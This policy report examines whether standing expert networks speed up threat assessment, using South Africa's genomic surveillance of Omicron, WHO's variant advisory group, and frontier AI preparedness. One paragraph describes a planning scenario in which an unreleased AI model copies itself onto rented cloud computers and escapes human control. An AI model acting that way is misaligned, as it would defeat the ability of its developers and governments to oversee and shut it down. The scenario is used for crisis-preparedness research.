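# Standing expert networks and the speed of threat assessment, from pathogens to frontier AI

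## What fast threat characterization requires

A standing expert network is a set of people and organisations that keep agreed contacts, data channels, methods and roles in place between emergencies. Public health bodies, software companies and nuclear regulators maintain such networks, and their members have sometimes assessed a new danger within days. In November 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) took no more than three days to put the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in its top category of concern.

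The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, supports the idea that such speed depends on earlier preparation. In *Scientific Advice During Crises*, it concluded that governments must build preparedness "in times of calm, not in the moment of crisis". Its evidence came from a survey of 18 countries and the European Union and from a 2017 workshop, both on natural hazards and disease. Governments have since begun to ask whether the same holds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

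### Between detection and response

Threat characterization means working out what a new threat is, how severe it is, whom it affects and how certain those answers are. Suppose the tap water in a small town turns brown one morning. A resident detects the problem and rings the water company. The company's chemist then characterizes it by finding out whether the colour comes from rust or sewage, which streets have it and whether infants can drink the water. The company can respond by closing a valve and flushing the pipes.

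The steps overlap in practice. A careful water company tells people to stop drinking the water before the chemist has finished testing it, and the chemist's first result may send staff to look for more brown taps. It still helps to distinguish the steps, because one can be fast while the next is slow. An alarm can go off within minutes, and it may be weeks before anyone knows what it means.

The OECD calls the middle step "sense-making", and its council listed it separately from early detection in a 2014 recommendation. For AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) similarly places "analysis" between detection and remediation. But its definition of an AI incident covers only systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. It excludes a model that works as its makers intended but turns out to be able to do something dangerous.

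WHO's *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool* sets out a procedure for characterizing threats. National teams consider the hazard, people's exposure to it and the context, including the country's capacity to respond. They then judge likelihood and impact, record what they do not know, and state how confident they are in the result. Being able to record low confidence lets assessors report early instead of waiting until they are certain.

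A first assessment is the first judgement by a recognised body that decision-makers can act on, even if the body later revises it. In the brown-water case, it might be a notice at noon to boil all water east of the river. A scientist's post on social media may come sooner and may be right, but it lacks the authority of a recognised body, so officials must still decide whom to believe.

WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* sets out a short procedure for the earliest hours of an outbreak or a chemical leak. Officials score an event on whether the hazard is high-threat, who is exposed, how severe the effects are, how far it could spread, and what capacity exists to cope. In urgent circumstances, they may do this before anyone has fully verified the event. The score leads to immediate actions fixed in advance, and officials update the score as information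 arrives.

Revision is routine in the fuller assessments too. WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* lists a second version for an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, dated 26 May 2026. The third followed two weeks later and also covered neighbouring countries. The mpox assessment had reached its sixth version by February. Speed therefore means the time to the first usable version. Accuracy needs a separate check, since a body could always be first by guessing.

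### Networks, ad hoc groups and surge capacity

A water company belongs to a small standing network if it has a chemist on call, fixed sampling points, last year's readings and the direct number of the health office. An ad hoc group consists of experts assembled for one event, with no prior mandate or structure of their own, as when a mayor has to call the nearest university to find someone who knows about pipes. Surge capacity means extra experts whom a body can bring in quickly for an emergency, such as laboratory staff from the next county.

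Both surge capacity and improvisation bring in outsiders, but with surge capacity the paperwork is done in advance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the US government could call on outside AI specialists. It reports that a crisis would require them within days or weeks, but even expedited routes into federal service routinely take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. The institute also argues that looking for qualified people once a crisis has begun wastes time.

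Those delays are specific to government employment. An ad hoc group of experts who already know one another, and who need neither a contract nor a clearance, can start the same afternoon. But surge capacity requires someone to have kept the list, signed the agreements and run the checks beforehand, so it is better understood as part of a standing network than as a substitute for one.

### Five questions for every network

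The same five questions apply to a virus-sequencing consortium, a nuclear emergency centre and anything that governments might build for AI, even though the first two have little equipment or training in common.

The first person to see a sign of a threat is often far from the body that will eventually make the official assessment. It may be a doctor with an odd case or a system administrator with a slow server. The OECD found that informal networks can be critical at this stage, and gave the example of clinical research networks, whose members often help to make sense of an outbreak before the formal process begins. How quickly a threat is characterized depends on how many steps lie between the first observer and the people able to interpret the observation.

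Fast threat characterization requires evidence to reach the assessors, but whoever holds it may have reasons to withhold it. A state may fear trade restrictions, a researcher may want to publish first, and a company may have secrets to protect. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which states report outbreaks to WHO, exist partly to overcome such reluctance, and WHO sends its conclusions back to national contact points through a secure website. The OECD recommends data-sharing frameworks of this kind, ideally with common formats, and notes that the negotiation itself teaches the parties how the others work. It adds that a framework's usefulness depends on the arrangements for carrying it out.

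The third question is *which methods and baselines exist beforehand*. A baseline is data on the normal state, collected in advance so that something new stands out against it, like the chemist's readings from last year. A method can be as simple as a shared vocabulary. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident scale, which lets people in different countries understand a reactor event without arguing over terms during it.

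*Who has the mandate to convene experts and issue a judgement?* A mandate is recognised authority to do both, and to demand or receive evidence. WHO has an explicit procedure. Staff carry out a rapid risk assessment, which helps the Director-General decide whether to convene an Emergency Committee. The committee then uses the same assessment when it considers whether the event is an international emergency. Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection similarly have rules that settle who convenes and who escalates before anything happens. He finds no agreed escalation path for frontier AI.

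Even where mandates exist, outsiders may not know who holds them. The OECD's team struggled to find the right people to answer its survey on crisis advice, although it had expert nominations, conference records and the contact lists of two existing networks. It treated this difficulty as a finding. A foreign ministry would have only hours to make the same search during an emergency.

Mengesha explains why preparedness so often goes unfunded between emergencies. It is a public good. Everyone benefits, but the costs fall on those who keep capacity on standby, so each party has reason to wait for another to pay. Monitoring that loses its funding shrinks to occasional check-ins, which give no early warning, and the poor results make the next budget harder to defend. He is writing about AI developers and their regulators, but the reasoning applies equally well to a virus laboratory. The OECD proposes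 dedicated funding for advisers and their institutions in quiet years, regular exercises, and a contingency fund that scientific networks can draw on immediately in a crisis.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the belief that preparation explains speed is that fast assessment is impossible without a standing network. The weak version is that a standing network makes fast assessment more likely and less dependent on luck.

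A single clear case of an ad hoc group reaching a sound first assessment within days would disprove the strong form of the claim. The Morris worm of 1988 is an obvious candidate, because programmers at several universities took it apart in that time, before any national response centre for computer attacks existed. But a determined defender of the claim can find a network behind any group that moved quickly. The programmers, for example, had colleagues they could telephone. If contacts like these count as a network, no case could disprove the claim, and it is worth very little.

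In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examined past crises for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They concluded in its recommendations that crises seldom create new mechanisms and more often put existing ones to work. Yet Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite the same paper for the view that response networks formed during the crises, not before them. The cases can support both readings, since the Chatham House paper classes the response to WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, as networked and the response to COVID-19 as improvised.

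A fair test must therefore hold to the definition, which requires contacts, data channels, methods and roles to have been established by agreement before the event. Acquaintance alone does not count. Some cases will still meet the definition only in part, such as a clinical research network that has methods and contacts in place but no mandate.

The weak form is a claim about likelihood, so no single case can refute it. Evidence against it could come from a comparison showing that standing networks were no faster, or no more consistent, than ad hoc groups facing threats of similar difficulty. Delays that a network itself causes would also count, for instance when experts who know the answer wait for the official body to speak. A fair comparison is hard to make because only quick successes become famous, and because countries rich enough to maintain networks also tend to have better laboratories,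 which would speed up an ad hoc group too.

Observers' accounts of the pandemic lean towards the weak form. Craig reports in *Crises demand advance preparation and an ability to cope with uncertainty* that governments had to draw on trust and capability built in "peacetime", and that a representative of a country without strong existing systems found the early stages extremely difficult. This is testimony from people who work on science advice, and it includes no comparison of times.

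There is also evidence that standing networks can fall short. The OECD's *Scientific advice in crises* (2022), a workshop report on the lessons of COVID-19, records that the pandemic challenged existing advisory systems. An influenza pandemic was the top risk on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues recount that the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. When a network has prepared for the wrong threat, its members may be slower to see what is new than people with no plan to defend.

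### Why governments now ask this about AI

With frontier AI, the threat to be assessed can change from one model to the next. In a briefing on a presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes systems that find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with minimal human input. When a developer discovers such a capability shortly before a planned release, officials may have days to decide how serious it is. Any laboratory with a sample can sequence a virus, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model and its internal test results, which together make up most of the evidence about it.

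President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reflects that dependence. Under its voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. In August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

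Staffing is as much of a problem as access. In the June memorandum, the White House also told officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, interprets this as a tacit admission that the government cannot permanently employ the experts it would need in a crisis. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a federal task force on AI's risks and opportunities has 120 days to deliver its analysis. That is reasonable for a policy review but far too long for a first assessment. China shares the concern, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

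Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this a government could improvise. In one of their scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need to know whom to consult and what legal power they had to shut it down. The team rated 13 of the 65 government functions it had identified against a range of such scenarios, and judged that a competent state would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Existing institutions could do part of the work where AI worsened a biological or cyber threat, but much less where humans lost control of a system. The team made the ratings itself, at most two per function, and offers them as an illustration of the method.

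## South Africa's genomic surveillance network

WHO classified Omicron within three days, and laboratories in southern Africa had already found, checked and published the variant before WHO's advisers assessed it. The South African laboratories worked through the Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa (NGS-SA), a consortium then eighteen months old. Its members regularly sequenced a small sample of the country's COVID-19 viruses and had found one dangerous variant this way the year before.

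### From a swab to a named lineage

Genomic surveillance means reading the genetic material of a virus from many patients, week after week, to see how it changes. Laboratories use leftover swabs that have tested positive, but few countries can sequence all of them, so laboratories choose a sample. *Identification of SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant using spike gene target failure* (Subramoney, Mtileni and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at one Johannesburg hospital laboratory picked swabs at random each week across dates and collection sites, leaving out those with too little virus to read well. Random selection shows how common each variant is, while sequencing only the cases that puzzled doctors would exaggerate the threat.

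Staff then copy the viral genome in fragments, run the fragments through a sequencing machine and use software to join the readings into one sequence of about 30,000 letters. Network members de Oliveira, Venter and colleagues explained in *Here's what Omicron can tell us about how COVID-19 variants are discovered* (2021) that they compare every new sequence with the baseline of viruses they know to be circulating in South Africa and the world. If a sequence differs in several ways at once, the team investigates further.

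Laboratories share their genomes through GISAID, a non-profit online database whose users must accept terms that protect contributors. *Alarming COVID variants show vital role of genomic surveillance* (Cyranoski, 2021) reports that by January 2021 the database held more than 360,000 genomes of the COVID-19 virus from over 140 countries. Sharing lets a laboratory see whether anyone else has found the same unusual virus.

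People in different countries also need one name for a new variant. The Pango system, which a group of evolutionary biologists proposed in 2020, divides the virus's family tree into lineages. *A generalized lineage nomenclature for viral genomic epidemiology* (Colquhoun, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for naming a new lineage. It must differ from its parent by at least one mutation, be spreading from person to person, and matter for public health, for instance because it is growing fast. There must also be enough good genomes to judge whether it meets these conditions.

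Curators choose reference genomes that define the lineage, and software then assigns other genomes to it. The name records descent, so BA.2.75 is the 75th lineage that curators named under BA.2. The curators were willing to name lineages early and correct them later, which Colquhoun and colleagues say let researchers use the definitions quickly. WHO takes the same approach in its early risk assessments.

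### A new network in old HIV laboratories

South African scientists founded the genomic surveillance network NGS-SA in May 2020, with initial funding from the country's Department of Science and Innovation and its Medical Research Council. The founding paper, *A genomics network established to respond rapidly to public health threats* (Msomi, Mlisana and colleagues, 2020), set a target of at least 10,000 genomes and reported 500 by 27 July. Its six principles included sequencing samples close to where patients gave them, accepting any make of sequencing machine, sharing data quickly and writing timely reports for policymakers.

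The network's first members were five of the largest laboratories of the National Health Laboratory Service, which tests public-sector patients, and the universities attached to them. They were in Bloemfontein, Cape Town, Durban, Johannesburg and Tygerberg. Adepoju (2021) writes in *Why South Africa keeps detecting COVID-19 variants like omicron* that private diagnostic companies joined later. He dates the launch to June, when the laboratories received their government grant.

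The network was older than either date suggests. *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity* (Bhiman and Moore, 2022) reports that seven of the network's eight leaders had worked on HIV. South Africa treats more than 4.8 million people with antiretroviral drugs and must watch for resistance to them, so its laboratories already had sequencing machines and people who could interpret the results. They also had tests from HIV vaccine research that show whether antibodies block a virus. Facilities for tuberculosis and animal-borne diseases let them grow live coronavirus safely. Other programmes had already paid for this capacity, and the 2020 grants extended it to a new virus and added a set of working agreements.

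The network still lacked the money to sequence large numbers of samples, Cyranoski reports, so it settled for a random 50 to 100 a week. De Oliveira's presentation *Building Genomics Networks in Africa* lists late deliveries of chemicals, customs problems and import permits among the obstacles to sequencing across the continent.

### The rehearsal of 2020

In mid-November 2020, doctors in the Eastern Cape province called Tulio de Oliveira, who led a genetics laboratory in Durban, because their hospitals were filling up and they did not know why. In less than a week he had sequenced 16 samples, all of which carried a similar and unusually large set of mutations. He then asked the other NGS-SA laboratories for samples from elsewhere. KTVZ's *Coronavirus variant discoveries in UK and South Africa began with a bet* reports that a colleague in Stellenbosch, more than 700 kilometres away, bet him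 a bottle of wine that the variant had not become dominant there, but it accounted for 58 of her 67 samples.

On 4 December de Oliveira emailed the WHO official who ran its working group on the virus's evolution and asked for a place on that day's agenda. He told the scientists on the call about a mutation called N501Y and urged them to look for it in their own countries. Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh did so and found a different variant with the same mutation spreading in south-east England. The South African variant was later named Beta and the British one Alpha. Medical Xpress (2021) dates the first report of Beta to 18 December, two weeks after the informal warning.

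The laboratories then studied the effects of the mutations. Bhiman and Moore write that within six weeks of identifying Beta, the laboratories had shown that blood plasma from 48% of people who had recovered from earlier variants could not neutralise it at all. A trial then found that the AstraZeneca vaccine gave only 10.4% protection against infection, and South Africa halted its roll-out days after the first doses arrived. The trial's participants were fairly young, so it could not measure protection against severe illness. That protection later turned out to be good, and Bhiman and Moore regret the decision to halt the roll-out. The scientists had assessed protection against infection quickly and well, but the vaccine's value depended largely on its protection against severe illness.

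### November 2021

A year later the country was in a lull, with 100 to 200 new cases a day. Early in November, laboratory technicians in Pretoria noticed in routine work that the common TaqPath test, which is designed to detect three pieces of the virus's genome, was detecting only two in some clearly positive samples. The missing piece was part of the gene for the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. Virologists call this result S-gene target failure. It can happen when a mutation has deleted the stretch that the test targets.

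The result stood out because the laboratories knew what to expect. The Alpha variant caused the same failure, but a scientist at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD), the state's public health institute, recalled in NDTV's *It Was Scary* (2021) that they had not seen Alpha in South Africa since August. Lancet Laboratories, a large private testing company, raised the alert on 15 November. Sequencers then prioritised samples missing the signal, instead of waiting for the variant to appear in the weekly random sample.

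On Friday 19 November Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, read the genomes of eight such samples, taken from patients three to five days earlier. All eight belonged to an unknown lineage with so many mutations that she suspected a mistake. With one telephone call to a colleague, Daniel Amoako, a sequencer at the NICD, she passed the evidence from a private company to the national institute. His team spent the weekend repeating the work, then tested 32 routine samples from several places in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. They found the new virus in 29 of them, according to the main scientific account, *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022).

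Botswana had meanwhile found the same virus through its own weekly surveillance, which picked up four strange genomes on 17 and 18 November in samples from visitors on a diplomatic mission. The laboratory that warned the health ministry on 22 November had also been built for HIV. South Africa and Botswana both put genomes on GISAID on 23 November, and the NICD team saw that Botswana and Hong Kong had matching cases. Anne von Gottberg of the NICD told Adepoju that Botswana's upload convinced her colleagues that their own sequences were not an error.

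Botswana's discovery also helps to separate the network's contribution from luck. The missing signal was a lucky accident of one PCR test's design. Omicron soon split into several branches, and Subramoney and colleagues note that one of them, BA.2, lacks the deletion that causes the signal to go missing. If BA.2 had spread first, the PCR results would have looked normal. But Botswana's routine sequencing did not depend on the signal, so the region would probably still have found Omicron within about the same week. The missing signal was more useful for showing how far Omicron had already spread. Of 175 positive samples that Subramoney's team chose at random from the second half of November, 173 lacked the signal, and nearly all of those sequenced were confirmed as Omicron.

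Sharing the genomes brought in outside scientists at once. Cousins's *This new COVID-19 variant only has 10 cases* reported that Tom Peacock, a virologist at Imperial College London, had drawn attention to the 32 mutations in the spike protein when only ten genomes were public. Peacock also pointed out that a case in Hong Kong implied the variant had spread more widely than ten sequences suggested. Pango's curators named the lineage B.1.1.529 on 24 November.

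NGS-SA had no authority to declare an international threat, and did not need it to prompt a WHO assessment. Its findings went to the health department on 23 November, as the NICD team recalled, or on the 24th, according to the scientific account. NICD and department officials notified WHO on 24 November, and WHO's advisers gave the variant its top category two days later. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) confirms the notification date.

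How fast this was depends on when the clock starts. The dates below come from Viana and colleagues, apart from the report to WHO.

| Starting point | Days to the report to WHO | Days to WHO's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known South African sample, 8 November | 16 | 18 |
| Lancet's alert, 15 November | 9 | 11 |
| First genomes read in South Africa, 19 November | 5 | 7 |
| First genomes on GISAID, 23 November | 1 | 3 |

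The famous three days were thus the last part of a process that took eleven days from the first alert. Viana and colleagues later estimated from differences among the genomes that the common ancestor of the main Omicron branch existed around 9 October. Omicron probably then spread for weeks before anyone was suspicious, at a level too low for a small random sample to catch.

In November the scientists could describe the variant's mutations and show that it was widespread in Gauteng, and the diagnostic tests they had checked could still detect it. De Oliveira and colleagues said they did not know whether it spread faster than Delta, caused worse disease or escaped vaccines. Researchers working on those questions expected to need another three or four weeks. A first assessment was possible because WHO could act on a worrying genome and a rising share of cases without waiting for findings on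 severity.

### Britain's larger consortium

NGS-SA's founders compared it to the COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK), which began in March 2020. Sharon Peacock, the Cambridge microbiologist who chaired COG-UK, met resistance at first because coronaviruses mutate slowly and some researchers expected her to find many meaningless changes. She won a £20 million grant and put the consortium together in a few weeks. Cyranoski reports that by January 2021 Britain accounted for 45% of the coronavirus genomes on GISAID and had shared genomes from nearly 5% of its infections. South Africa had published 24,000 genomes by December 2021, about 0.8% of its confirmed cases.

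Those numbers gave Britain a far more detailed picture, but volume alone did not determine who noticed which variant. Rambaut's team found Alpha among COG-UK's tens of thousands of sequences after de Oliveira had told them which mutation to look for. De Oliveira described his own effort as small "but consistent and methodical". A modest sample can reveal a variant that is taking over if doctors and testing laboratories know whom to call when something looks wrong. It is much less likely to catch a variant that is still rare.

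The United States had money and excellent laboratories but still lagged behind Britain and South Africa in the pandemic's first year. Its sequencing programme, SPHERES, started in May 2020, but by January 2021 the country had shared genomes from less than 0.3% of its infections. American scientists told KTVZ that they lost time finding the laboratories that held patients' samples, asking them to keep the samples and negotiating legal agreements to obtain them. In Britain and South Africa, the people who tested and the people who sequenced typically worked for the same national service. The comparison is rough because Britain also spent far more on sequencing, though South Africa did not.

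Both consortia were improvised after the coronavirus first appeared. Peacock said that "there was no playbook" for setting hers up. Both had become standing networks by the time the variants emerged.

### The price of reporting first

Britain, Israel and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa soon after the announcement. By 16 December laboratories had found Omicron in 87 countries. Several scientists pointed out that it might not have arisen in southern Africa, because a variant is found where someone is looking for it. Seven South African scientists protested in *The Lancet* that their region would "pay a heavy economic and societal price for sharing information", as Adepoju reports.

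Some South Africans directed their anger at the people who had found the virus. Amoako received messages telling his team to stop looking for variants, and Wolfgang Preiser, a virologist at Stellenbosch University, received hate mail. Preiser told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that other governments might learn to hide such findings, but he thought they were more likely to decide that looking was not worth the expense.

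His second worry is more serious. A state that must report what it knows can avoid the duty by sequencing less. South Africa's conduct is somewhat reassuring, because foreign governments imposed severe travel bans on it over Beta, and a year later it still notified WHO within a day of the first uploads. But South Africa is one country with unusually committed scientists, and we can't tell from its example how many others quietly did less.

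Early sharing also brought rewards, but they went to laboratories rather than to the businesses that had lost foreign customers. In January 2022, *Huge investments to bolster South Africa's genomics capability* (Kew, 2022) reported that foreign backers were paying for new laboratories and training across a dozen institutions, which might hire up to a thousand people. A scheme to encourage early reporting would have to compensate the wider economy as well as reward the laboratories.

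### Funding and data in 2025 and 2026

NGS-SA has survived by widening its work. A project that supplies the network with equipment, chemicals and skilled staff had expanded by April 2025 to cover malaria, cholera and influenza as well as COVID-19 (World Bank, 2025). Elsewhere on the continent, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the sequencing company Illumina broadened their joint programme in the same way in November 2023, according to *The Case for Genomic Surveillance in Africa*. Diseases that are always present give staff a reason to keep the machines running between emergencies. But project money has an end date, and a supplier's help depends on its commercial plans.

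The shared parts of the system look more fragile than the laboratories. GISAID counted 17.6 million coronavirus sequences on 31 January 2026, but that running total does not show how many countries still contribute each week. Access to the data narrowed on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped updating the file that had fed Nextstrain since the first weeks of the pandemic. Nextstrain is a widely used website that draws the virus's family tree. GISAID gave limited resources as the reason in its email announcing the change, according to *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025). Two other tracking services, covSPECTRUM and outbreak.info, also lost their feeds.

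GISAID later gave further reasons for the cut-off in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It accused an unnamed biologist of passing data to people who had not accepted its terms, and a dashboard's developers of no longer using their feed as promised. It also said that hardly anyone was downloading the regional data packages that Nextstrain's developer prepared. Nextstrain's team disputes that this justified the cut-off. Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) announced that the GISAID-based analyses would stay on hold indefinitely, while weekly updates continued from open databases. Those databases are a poor substitute if GISAID (2026) is right that the average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID.

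GISAID has a case for enforcing its terms, because contributors who fear losing control of their data may stop sharing. But the dispute shows how much the network's speed depended on a channel that one organisation can close by email. In November 2021, the NICD team learned through it of the matching cases in Botswana and Hong Kong on the same day it entered its own data. Think Global Health warns that a similar interruption early in the next pandemic would be devastating.

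Volunteers, mostly academics, have sorted SARS-CoV-2 into thousands of lineages under the Pango naming system, which health agencies, universities and companies all use. Colquhoun and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no organisation exists to fund such naming systems. They propose that public health laboratories and universities share the upkeep under a central body, as established disease surveillance networks do.

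## WHO's variant advisory group and its laboratory networks

South African scientists could find and describe Omicron, but only WHO could assign it an international category. WHO sought advice from a panel of up to 20 outside scientists, now called the Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE). The panel assessed Omicron in November 2021 using categories that WHO had published earlier that year. It also drew on the practice of pooling laboratory results through WHO, which influenza scientists began in 1952.

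### Members, rules and method

WHO created the panel in June 2020 as a working group to follow changes in the COVID-19 virus. It began within the network of reference laboratories that confirmed countries' COVID-19 test results, according to WHO's *Catalog of Advisory Groups, Networks and Partnerships relevant to Pandemic Preparedness* (2023). It became a formal advisory group only in November 2021 (Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants*, 2022). It had therefore been a formal group for at most a few weeks when Omicron appeared, but the working group had existed for 17 months.

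WHO draws most of the advisory group's members from the laboratory network and adds a few others to fill gaps in expertise. Together, the members cover sequencing, computer analysis of genomes, experiments on cells and animals, epidemiology and the treatment of patients. They keep their jobs at other institutions. The chair in 2026, Anne von Gottberg, works at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, and WHO lists other members at a Berlin hospital and Canada's public health agency.

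WHO (2020) requires every expert adviser to declare on a disclosure form any financial, professional and other interests that bear on the work, including those of close family. WHO's terms for a sister group, which advises on emergency listing of medical products, also forbid members to take instructions from any government (WHO, 2020). WHO reviews the forms before appointing members or keeping them on.

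Such rules deal with money and political pressure better than with scientists' attachment to their own discoveries. Von Gottberg's institute confirmed Omicron, and she wrote the paper about the group's methods with colleagues including Tulio de Oliveira, whose team found Beta, and Andrew Rambaut, whose team found Alpha. These ties help a discoverer reach the assessors with one email, as de Oliveira did in December 2020, but they also mean that the experts may have to judge evidence from a colleague's laboratory or their own.

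WHO says only that the group meets regularly. In 2023, it met on 3 January about the surge of infections in China, and by August WHO had published six assessments of three Omicron descendants, returning to one of them in January, February and June.

Members choose a category using a Delphi method, in which experts typically give their judgements separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They start with genomes from public databases and compare the variant's mutations with a list of those that laboratories have linked to faster spread, immune escape or worse disease. Then they look for signs that the variant is spreading or making people sicker. Subissi and colleagues justify this second step with the Theta variant, which had several of the most worrying mutations but hardly spread.

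The group advises WHO, which decides whether to designate a variant. WHO's European office blurred this division when it wrote in *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021) that the group itself had designated the variant. Leaving the decision to WHO lets scientists assess the evidence without also answering for the diplomatic consequences. National authorities may still classify variants themselves.

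### Categories written before Omicron

In February 2021, nine months before Omicron, WHO proposed definitions for two categories of variant in a special edition of its *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2021). It set a low threshold for a variant of interest so that laboratories would report possible dangers early, and a high one for a variant of concern to avoid diverting scarce staff and money to false alarms. By November WHO had tightened the definition of a variant of interest and added a lower category, the variant under monitoring. The table summarizes the definitions in WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021).

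| Category | Conditions in November 2021 | Main actions by WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Variant under monitoring | Mutations that may affect the virus and some sign of future risk, but no clear evidence of an effect | Compare it with other variants and track its spread |
| Variant of interest | Mutations with known or predicted effects, and growing spread in several countries or another sign of an emerging global risk | Also coordinate laboratory studies if necessary |
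| Variant of concern | A variant of interest that a comparison has shown to spread more easily, worsen the epidemic, change the disease for the worse, or weaken vaccines, treatments, tests or other measures | Consult the advisory group, announce the finding and review existing guidance |

The definitions had an escape clause. When necessary, WHO could designate a variant that did not meet every condition, in consultation with the group.

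WHO had also decided that any country finding a variant of concern should report the first cases under the International Health Regulations, publish the genomes and, if it could, study the variant in the field and the laboratory. Since May 2021, WHO had named variants of interest and concern with Greek letters, partly because names such as "the South African variant" stigmatised the country that had first reported the variant.

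### From report to decision in three days

South Africa's report reached WHO on Wednesday 24 November. WHO listed the lineage as a variant under monitoring the same day, according to Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases (2021). The listing committed WHO to little more than monitoring the lineage.

The advisory group met on Friday. Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, explained in UNifeed's *WHO / COVID-19 UPDATE* (2021) that it had to decide whether to classify the virus as a variant of interest or a variant of concern. The members had four kinds of evidence from South Africa. The virus had many mutations, some of them worrying. There were early signs that it reinfected people more often than other variants of concern. Cases seemed to be rising in almost every province. The missing signal on a common PCR test was spreading faster than in earlier surges, which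 suggested that the variant was outcompeting Delta.

The group recommended placing the variant in the top category. WHO announced the designation that day, named the variant Omicron, and made four requests to governments. Three of the four repeated the February list almost word for word.

On Sunday, WHO's *Enhancing Readiness for Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) rated the overall global risk as very high and listed the same three unknowns as the South African scientists: spread, vaccine protection and severity. WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021), published the same day, warned against reading too much into early reports. Hospital admissions were rising in South Africa, but perhaps only because more people were infected. The first reported patients were university students, who tend to have mild disease.

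Members only had to choose a category at Friday's meeting because the other steps had been agreed in advance. Otherwise, they would first have had to decide how dangerous a variant must be to justify a global warning. WHO would then have had to find a name, draft instructions and agree a reporting route with governments.

That choice still took judgement, because the evidence fell short of the written standard. The definition required a comparison that had "demonstrated" a harmful change, but WHO announced evidence "indicative of" one. Two days later, WHO still could not tell whether Omicron or something else was driving the rise in cases. The group must have read the definition generously or relied on the escape clause, which WHO's announcement did not mention.

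The early decision gained more than three weeks, because consistent evidence that Omicron spread significantly faster than Delta came only on 20 December, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference transcript* (2021). The warning was also right about the scale of the danger. In *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*, Attar Cohen, Mesfin and colleagues (2023) attribute at least 508 million cases and 1.7 million deaths to Omicron's descendants by June 2023. They explain the deaths mainly by the huge number of infections, since the disease was no more severe.

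Written criteria do not guarantee speed, however. WHO already had them when it made Delta a variant of interest on 4 April 2021, but it took another 37 days to move Delta to the top category. India had documented the first known samples the previous October. With Omicron, the group had a fast-growing share of cases in one well-sampled region and a cheap PCR marker that showed the growth almost daily. Its members had also just seen Delta's effects. Any of these may explain the difference in speed better than the definitions, which had changed only modestly.

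Other agencies also assessed the lineage quickly. The European Union's disease agency had classed it as a variant of interest by 25 November, a day before WHO's group met, and raised it to a variant of concern on the 26th. Japan took the same two steps on the 26th and the 28th. These agencies used the same public genomes as WHO and nearly the same vocabulary, so a capable national body could probably have reached the judgement alone. WHO's decision mattered more to countries without such a body.

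Severity took longer to judge for practical reasons. Laboratories need live virus to test whether antibodies block it, but Subissi and colleagues report that there is no central store of samples, international shipping is difficult, and tests differ between laboratories. Hospitals also seldom link a patient's records to the genome of the virus that infected them. Subissi and colleagues conclude from the group's experience that variants can spread faster than anyone can assess the threat.

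WHO revised its variant definitions in March 2023, when almost every circulating SARS-CoV-2 virus descended from Omicron. According to the review *Perspective Overview of Changing Population Immunity to COVID-19*, a variant of concern must now cause worse disease, seriously strain health systems or greatly weaken vaccine protection against severe illness. The stricter definition reduces false alarms, but it would have made Omicron hard to classify on 26 November 2021, when nobody had good evidence on any of the three criteria. The next fast decision may therefore depend even more on the experts' discretion.

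### The influenza network and the SARS laboratories of 2003

The laboratories that support TAG-VE follow a model established for influenza. WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System dates from 1952 and had 161 member institutions in 131 countries, areas and territories by October 2023. National influenza centres test patients' samples and send selected viruses to WHO's seven collaborating centres, specialised laboratories that examine how the viruses have changed. The system also includes four regulatory laboratories that help prepare vaccines.

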